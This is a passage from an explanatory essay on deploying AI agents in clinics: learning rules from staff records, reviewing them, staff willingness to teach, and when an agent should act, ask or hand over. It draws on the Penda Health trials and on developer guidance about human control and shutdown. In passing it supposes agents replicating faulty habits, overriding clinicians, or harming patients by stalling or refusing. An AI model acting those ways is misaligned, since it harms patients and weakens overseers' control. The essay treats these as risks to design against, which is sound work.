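All these routes can teach an agent something wrong. PRAXIS treats the project's existing code as the right answer, so if the code contains an old mistake, the agent will practise until it can reproduce it. Similarly, if the clinic's nurse tends to put off letters about back pain, an agent that learns from the clinic's records may learn to do so too, and it will apply her habit to every letter, including those her colleagues would have handled differently.

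Repetition can make a bad rule look well supported. When PRAXIS finds the same rule in several places, it combines their confidence scores as though they were independent. Two rules with a score of 0.7 become one with a score of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. This is reasonable if two developers reached the same conclusion separately, but not if one copied the other's code. Likewise, 50 letters sorted by one nurse are good evidence of what she does but weak evidence of what the clinic wants. *KUPAS MASTER* therefore records a repeated action as a habit, not a requirement, and keeps conflicting accounts from different practitioners side by side.

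Staff often keep using a workaround after the original problem has been fixed. Suppose the clinic's booking system crashed whenever someone entered a heart appointment, so staff began phoning the heart clinic. The supplier fixed the fault in June, but five months of records still show people phoning. An agent that learns from those records will keep phoning, and the heart clinic's receptionist may assume there is a good reason for the calls. Skill files don't solve this on their own. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) examines how flaws in skill files persist over time. Sundaresan notes that directories of who knows what in a company go out of date because busy people stop updating them.

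### Reviewing, dating and removing rules

The clinic can limit these problems by treating every learned rule as a draft until someone has checked it.

1. **Keep the event separate from the rule.** The agent stores what happened, such as a correction to one letter, and then proposes a rule. If the rule turns out to be wrong, staff can go back to the event and draw a better one.
2. **State where the rule applies and how binding it is.** A legal requirement, the clinic's usual practice and one nurse's preference need different labels.
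3. **Have a second practitioner look for exceptions.** This should be someone from another shift or team, who may not share the same habits. In the study by Song and colleagues, professionals made few changes to the knowledge a model had extracted from their work. The extracts may have been accurate, but people also tend to approve a tidy draft. "When would this be wrong?" is a better question than "Is this right?"
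4. **Try the rule on past cases.** Staff compare the agent's results with and without it, and include cases where it should make no difference.
5. **Set a review date and name an owner.** A change in software, staffing or policy should trigger an earlier review.
6. **Suspend the rule if nobody renews it.** The clinic keeps the old version and the reason for its removal. Otherwise the agent could learn the same rule again from old records.

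An entry in the clinic's skill file might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Before marking a letter routine, check the phone log for calls from the patient since the date of the letter. If the patient has reported getting worse, put the letter in the nurse's urgent tray. |
| Applies to | All adult referrals not already marked urgent |
| Exceptions | Calls about appointment times; calls about a different illness |
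| Reason | Letters can be two weeks old when they arrive |
| Status | Required by the clinic |
| Source | A nurse's correction of two letters on 3 March |
| Checked by | A nurse from the evening shift, 10 March |
| Test | Moved 6 of 200 past letters; the nurses agreed with 5 |
| Owner | Lead referral nurse |
| Next review | 10 September, or when the phone system changes |
| Remove if | The booking software starts to flag such calls itself |

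The entry has a second exception because the sixth letter in the test concerned a patient with an eye problem who had phoned about her knee. If the clinic buys new booking software in July, the lead nurse should check then whether the rule is still needed, rather than waiting until September.

Such reviews take time. The KUPAS system produced 13,113 rules and other items from the work of 20 practitioners. Checking each one for ten minutes would take nearly 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The clinic would do better with a few dozen entries about things the agent gets wrong. A short file is also easier for the agent to use, if the results for focused and exhaustive skills also apply to such files.

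### Whether staff are willing to teach

The procedure depends on practitioners being willing to share what they know. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, 30 of the 31 professionals asked to share their knowledge with other people agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share it with AI systems (76.7%). In a real department, those who refuse might include the only person who knows about the faxes.

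Both groups worried that someone would use their knowledge out of context. The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that their expertise gave them, and five of them mentioned a fear of being replaced, compared with one person in the other group. Sixteen of 31 people mentioned helping others as a reason to share with people, but only eight of 30 mentioned it as a reason to share with an AI system. Some of those eight saw sharing as a fair exchange, because they used AI tools that drew on other people's knowledge.

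Song and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to contribute, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no change. In the AI group, the chance to review, correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution scored 6.0, and credit for its reuse scored 6.1. Both scored significantly lower in the group sharing with people, at 5.3 and 5.0. Several people in the AI group wanted to know when a system used their contribution, so they could correct it if it was out of date. Others asked for a promise that their employer would not use their contributions to replace them or judge their performance.

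Giving credit is complicated because some participants wanted to stay anonymous. The clinic could keep the nurse's name in a private record, so the owner of the skill file can find her with questions, and let her choose whether colleagues see it. She could still get credit in her appraisal.

Workers may hold back more once they understand what their employer can do with their data. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes an experiment by Cullen, Li and Li with 971 people from an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI systems on records of people's behaviour, including their answers to the survey. The other half watched a similar video that did not mention AI training. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data. In the first group 41% refused, compared with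 25% in the second. The first group was also less willing to take part in future surveys at the same pay. The experiment involved survey data rather than professional expertise, but the effect could well be larger at work, because people have more to lose by giving away the knowledge that earns their salary.

Paying each worker more may not solve the problem. Suppose two nurses both know about the faxes. The clinic needs only one of them to tell the agent, so each has a reason to accept a small sum before the other does. Once one accepts, neither has anything left to bargain with. Cullen, Li and Li use an economic model to argue that workers should negotiate over their data together, which would remove this competition. But the workers they surveyed preferred to own and sell their data individually.

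Song and colleagues warn that consent means little if contributing is compulsory or automatic, as it would be if employers recorded everything staff do. Such recordings may also be incomplete, since workers told Cullen, Li and Li that they have considerable control over what their employers can see, for example by talking outside monitored channels. Sundaresan cites a study of military officers in which close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing, but another study in which monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more sharing. How monitoring affects sharing probably depends a good deal on its purpose and on whether staff believe what they are told about it.

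The right to withdraw a contribution can conflict with patient safety. If the nurse leaves after a dispute and withdraws the rule about the phone log, the agent may start to miss patients who have got worse. The clinic could agree with her in advance that it will delete her name, her conversations and her written reasoning on request, but will keep any safety rule that a second nurse has confirmed.

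## When an agent should act, ask or hand over

Even if the referral clinic's agent has learned the rule about the phone log, it can still do harm that a predictive model can't, because it also books the appointments. If it makes a mistake, a letter may go out before anyone has looked at it.

An agent that acts also removes the pauses in which staff used to supply missing context. When a nurse phones to arrange a patient's journey home, the transport clerk may ask whether anyone will be there to let the patient in. If an agent books online instead, staff may not notice that this question is no longer asked, because nobody designed it as a safety check. The Nevada nurse could refuse to give fluids to a dialysis patient only because a person had to act on the sepsis alert.

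### Five questions before acting

At each step of a task, an agent can act, ask someone for a fact before continuing, or hand the decision to a person. Five questions can help it choose.

1. Does the decision belong to someone else? If the law or the hospital reserves it for a doctor, the agent hands it over, however sure it is of the answer.
2. Can anyone undo the action, and until when? Staff can correct a draft letter at any time, but not a letter that the family doctor has already acted on.
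3. How much harm would a mistake do before someone put it right?
4. Does the plan depart from how staff here usually do the job? If so, the agent should assume that it is more likely to be wrong, because staff may have a reason that nobody wrote down.
5. What would it cost to interrupt someone? The agent should first look for the answer in the records, then ask whoever can answer most easily.

For steps the agent is allowed to take, the last four questions come down to a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong if it acts now, *q* the chance that it is still wrong after getting an answer, *L* the loss from a mistake and *c* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when

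(*p* − *q*) · *L* > *c*

This resembles the formal rule for deferral, except that the agent gets one fact from a person instead of giving up the whole case.

### A discharge with numbers

Suppose an agent is arranging at ten in the morning for Mrs Hale, who is 82, to go home after pneumonia. Interrupting the ward nurse costs £5, or about five minutes of her time, including the time she needs to return to her work. For simplicity, we assume the nurse's answers are always right, so *q* is zero.

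| What the agent plans to do | Chance of a mistake | Loss from a mistake | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft letter to the family doctor | 10% | £5 | £0.50 | Act |
| Book transport for 2 pm, which staff can change cheaply until noon | 20% | £10 | £2 | Act and tell the nurse |
| Cancel the evening care visits, because the record says her daughter lives with her | 5% | £600 | £30 | Ask the nurse |
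| Send the district nurse a form without the ward's usual phone call | 10% | £200 | £20 | Have the clerk make the call, at a cost of £2 |
| Leave her blood thinner off the medicine list, because a doctor stopped it last week | 3% | £5,000 | £150 | Hand over to the doctor |

If the agent waited until the afternoon to book transport, a wasted trip might cost £80 instead of £10. The expected loss would rise to £16, so asking first would be worthwhile.

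The agent can also save questions until it has to interrupt the nurse anyway. If a second question adds only £1 to the cost of an interruption, the agent should ask about the transport when it asks about the daughter, although the transport alone did not justify disturbing the nurse. Even at £1, it should not ask about the letter.

The doctor has to decide about the blood thinner because the agent has no authority to prescribe, however confident it is. This would be true even if the agent put the chance of a mistake at 0.1%, which would make the expected loss £5, less than the cost of the doctor's time, about £15. When the agent hands over, it should tell the doctor what it found, what is missing and when Mrs Hale is due to leave. In the meantime, it can continue with the letter.

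The percentages are the least reliable part of the calculation. An agent's own estimate of *p* will be far too low whenever it doesn't know about a relevant convention. A hospital could get better estimates by holding all the agent's actions as drafts for a month, much like a silent trial, and counting how often staff would have changed each kind of step.

### Three kinds of deference

An agent may have good reason to go along with something it would not have chosen. It may be following an instruction, trusting someone's knowledge or keeping to a routine whose purpose it doesn't know. These reasons are easy to confuse, and each stops being a good one in different circumstances.

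How far an agent should defer to an instruction depends on the authority of the person giving it. If the ward manager tells the agent to send no letters after six, it can comply without being told why. It should not follow an instruction that is illegal or would seriously endanger a patient. The more harm an instruction could do, the more explanation the agent should require before following it.

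An agent should defer to a person's knowledge when she is likely to be right about the matter at hand. The ward clerk may know more than the consultant about Mrs Hale's daughter and nothing about blood thinners. The person's authority is irrelevant here, and her confidence is a poor guide. The agent should not defer when it has better evidence. If the nurse says Mrs Hale has no allergies and the record describes a severe reaction to penicillin, the agent should show her the entry before going any further.

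The phone call to the district nurse is an established routine. If staff made the call in 190 of the last 200 discharges, they probably had a reason, although it may have disappeared when the form went online. Each call costs £2, so the agent can keep making them and ask about the routine when staff are less busy. It should stop once someone with authority confirms that the reason has gone. The agent should defer much less to an unexplained routine that endangers patients, treats some of them worse than others or breaks the law.

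An agent should handle evidence of bias carefully. Suppose the records show that staff phoned 90% of English-speaking patients after discharge but only 50% of those who needed an interpreter. Interpreters may have made the missing calls and logged them elsewhere, or the ward may have neglected these patients. If hospital policy is to call every patient, the agent should schedule a call for everyone and report the gap. If there is no such policy, it should take the figures to the ward manager rather than make up its own.

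An agent can object without taking over. Suppose the doctor leaves the blood thinner off the list and the agent then finds a cardiologist's note saying to restart it. The doctor may have missed the note, or she may know that Mrs Hale had a bleed overnight. The agent should show her the note, explain its concern and ask her to confirm her decision. It should not add the drug itself or write to the family doctor without telling her. If she confirms, the agent should send the list as she wrote it and record its objection. If she doesn't reply and Mrs Hale is about to leave, it should contact the next person on a contact list the hospital drew up beforehand.

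An agent can also do harm by refusing to continue. An hour's delay is usually harmless for a letter but may not be for an insulin order. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance what should happen at each step while the agent waits for an answer.

### When AI Consult interrupts

Some of the best field evidence on when to interrupt people comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. The officers use AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. The tool cannot prescribe or order anything, but during every visit it has to determine whether to interrupt the officer.

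*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers had to click a button to get advice from the first version of the tool, and used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks the notes in the background whenever the officer finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer may open or ignore. Only a red alert, for a serious safety problem, interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can still leave the decision unchanged.

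Penda first tried running these checks when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Early versions also raised red alerts over missing details of the patient's history that were reasonable to want but that officers at Penda did not usually record. The team therefore made the threshold more lenient, and it stopped the tool from recommending tests the clinics did not have. It added the green tick because officers had been waiting in case an alert was coming.

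In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. For the other half it ran invisibly, so the team could see which alerts those officers would have received. At first the visible alerts made little difference, and 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The team watched officers at work and found that the tool had become slow and that some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda sped up the tool, coached officers to write notes during the visit, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to help, and told officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

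Independent doctors rated a sample of the notes without knowing which officers had the tool. During the main period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Based on the other figures Korom and colleagues give, treatment errors occurred in roughly 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it. In the first month, before the coaching, officers with the tool made only about 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been chance. The coaching probably helped, but the tool also became faster around the same time, so their effects cannot be separated in this study.

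Another reason for caution is that OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The doctors judged written notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The doctors also found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was green, so an officer who took the lack of a warning as approval would often have been wrong.

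In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the tool was associated with an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more. Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better with the tool.

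*Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026) presents two studies of the tool as giving different results. They conflict less than they seem to, since one measured errors in notes and the other, a trial, measured what happened to patients, most of whom recover anyway. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, and it began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in its comparison group may already have learned from the alerts.

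Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, which gives some idea of what would happen if such a tool acted alone. The experts rated 918 as wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. An officer could reject those 42, but an agent able to change prescriptions would have carried them out. But the officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716. An agent acting alone might therefore have done better on average, but whether that would be acceptable depends on how much harm the 42 could do, which the ratings do not measure.

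AI Consult may be most useful when it prompts a practitioner to examine the patient again. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed, though she heard the murmur herself through her stethoscope.

### Writing down where a rule stops

A hospital's procedures usually specify what an agent should do but leave out the cases where doing it went wrong. In August 2026, Li and Zhao proposed in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that organisations write down these cases along with their rules.

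Their method starts with a judgment specific enough that a real case could contradict it. One example is that when a customer disputes a price, support staff should acknowledge the customer's feelings before discussing a solution. Staff write down that this works when the customer is upset and has not yet said what they want. Then they recall a real case in which it failed. One customer kept asking how much the refund would be and grew more frustrated with each expression of sympathy. The customers in these cases needed different kinds of response, so the agent has to find out which kind a customer needs before it acts. If it can't, it hands the case over to a person, who then knows what to judge. Neither the agent nor that person would know this from an instruction to "escalate complex cases".

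After each new case, staff check whether the result fits the boundary, means the boundary should move, or reveals a factor nobody had listed. In Mrs Hale's hospital, the rule might be to cancel evening care for patients who live with a relative. That rule failed last winter when a patient's son was abroad, so the agent needs to know who will be at home tonight.

Li and Zhao point out that a rule which records only where it applies does not distinguish between two other situations. In one, staff know that the rule fails, and the agent should do something else. In the other, nobody knows yet whether the rule applies to the case, and the agent should ask. An agent that treats both as "the rule does not apply" cannot tell whether to do something else or ask.

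Li and Zhao also offer a rough way to judge how many exceptions are still missing. If each discharge has a chance *r* of revealing a new kind of exception, the chance of seeing none in 60 discharges is (1 − *r*)⁶⁰. That is below 5% if *r* is above about 4.9%, so after 60 discharges with no new kind of exception, the hospital can be fairly confident that *r* is no higher than that. The calculation assumes that cases are independent, the mix of patients stays the same and staff report what goes wrong. If staff have stopped reporting because the records carry their names, an incomplete list of exceptions will look complete.

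The proposal is untested, and Li and Zhao present it as a set of hypotheses. They say it would be weaker if the extra structure only made rules longer, or if different analysts drew different boundaries from the same cases. They suggest trying it on cases where someone has deliberately withheld a fact the agent needs, which would also test whether agents ask when their instructions are incomplete.

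A hospital could run such a test on its own records, for example by taking 100 past discharges and removing one necessary fact from half of them. If the agent asked for the missing fact in 40 of the 50 incomplete cases and asked an unnecessary question in 15 of the complete ones, it would have caught 80% of the gaps, and 73% of its questions (40 of 55) would have been needed. The hospital needs both figures because an agent that asked every time would catch all the gaps, but half its questions would be unnecessary. The hospital should also check whether the agent asked someone who could have known the answer.

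### What developers ask of their models

Two AI developers have published general guidance on these choices. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. When a business gives Claude an unexplained instruction, Claude should usually assume there is a plausible reason and follow it, as a new employee would. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt to instructions that could do more harm.

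Under the constitution, Claude should also respect standards that users have not stated and might not mention even if asked about their goals, which is close to a description of tacit knowledge. Claude should avoid assuming too much about what people really want, and should ask when there is "genuine ambiguity". If it disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can object but should still try to fix it the user's way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out but need not fix them.

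A model can use experience of other workplaces to infer standards that are much the same everywhere, such as not switching to another programming language halfway through a job. It cannot infer from that experience that a particular ward phones the district nurse, which a new employee would probably learn by overhearing a colleague make the call.

Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

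Anthropic also puts human oversight first, and wants Claude to stop when the company genuinely tells it to, even if Claude disagrees. But Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they consider excessive caution harmful. Judgment is a poor safeguard when an agent does not know what it is missing, so requiring it to fail rather than improvise has some appeal on an unfamiliar ward. However, a failed discharge can keep a patient in hospital for another night.

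Both documents describe intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce the behaviour they want, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. A hospital would still have to test how an agent behaves and write its own list of decisions that staff should make.

### Does asking defeat the purpose?

An agent that keeps asking questions may save no time. Suppose Mrs Hale's discharge also involves 40 small steps like the draft letter. If the agent handles them alone, the expected cost of correcting its mistakes is £20. If it asks the nurse about each one, the interruptions cost £200, or more than three hours of her time. She could probably arrange the whole discharge herself in less time.

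Too many questions also make each answer less reliable. Korom and colleagues noted that officers may begin to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low. If the nurse gets so tired of questions that her answers catch only half of the agent's mistakes, asking about the daughter prevents an expected loss of £15 instead of £30. That question still has a net benefit of £5, but some less important questions would no longer be worth asking.

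The agent should still ask some questions, though these are good arguments against asking about everything. It can look things up, save its questions for one conversation and turn the answers into rules that a second practitioner checks. It should then ask fewer questions as it learns how the ward works. If it doesn't, the work may vary too much from case to case, and the hospital should consider giving the task back to a person.

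An agent should still ask some questions that nearly always get the same answer. Nineteen times out of 20, the nurse will say that the relative is at home, and she may reasonably find the question tiresome. It is worth the £5 it costs because the answer will be different for the twentieth patient. The nurse is less likely to answer carelessly if the agent asks "Who will be with her tonight?" than if it asks for approval of the plan.
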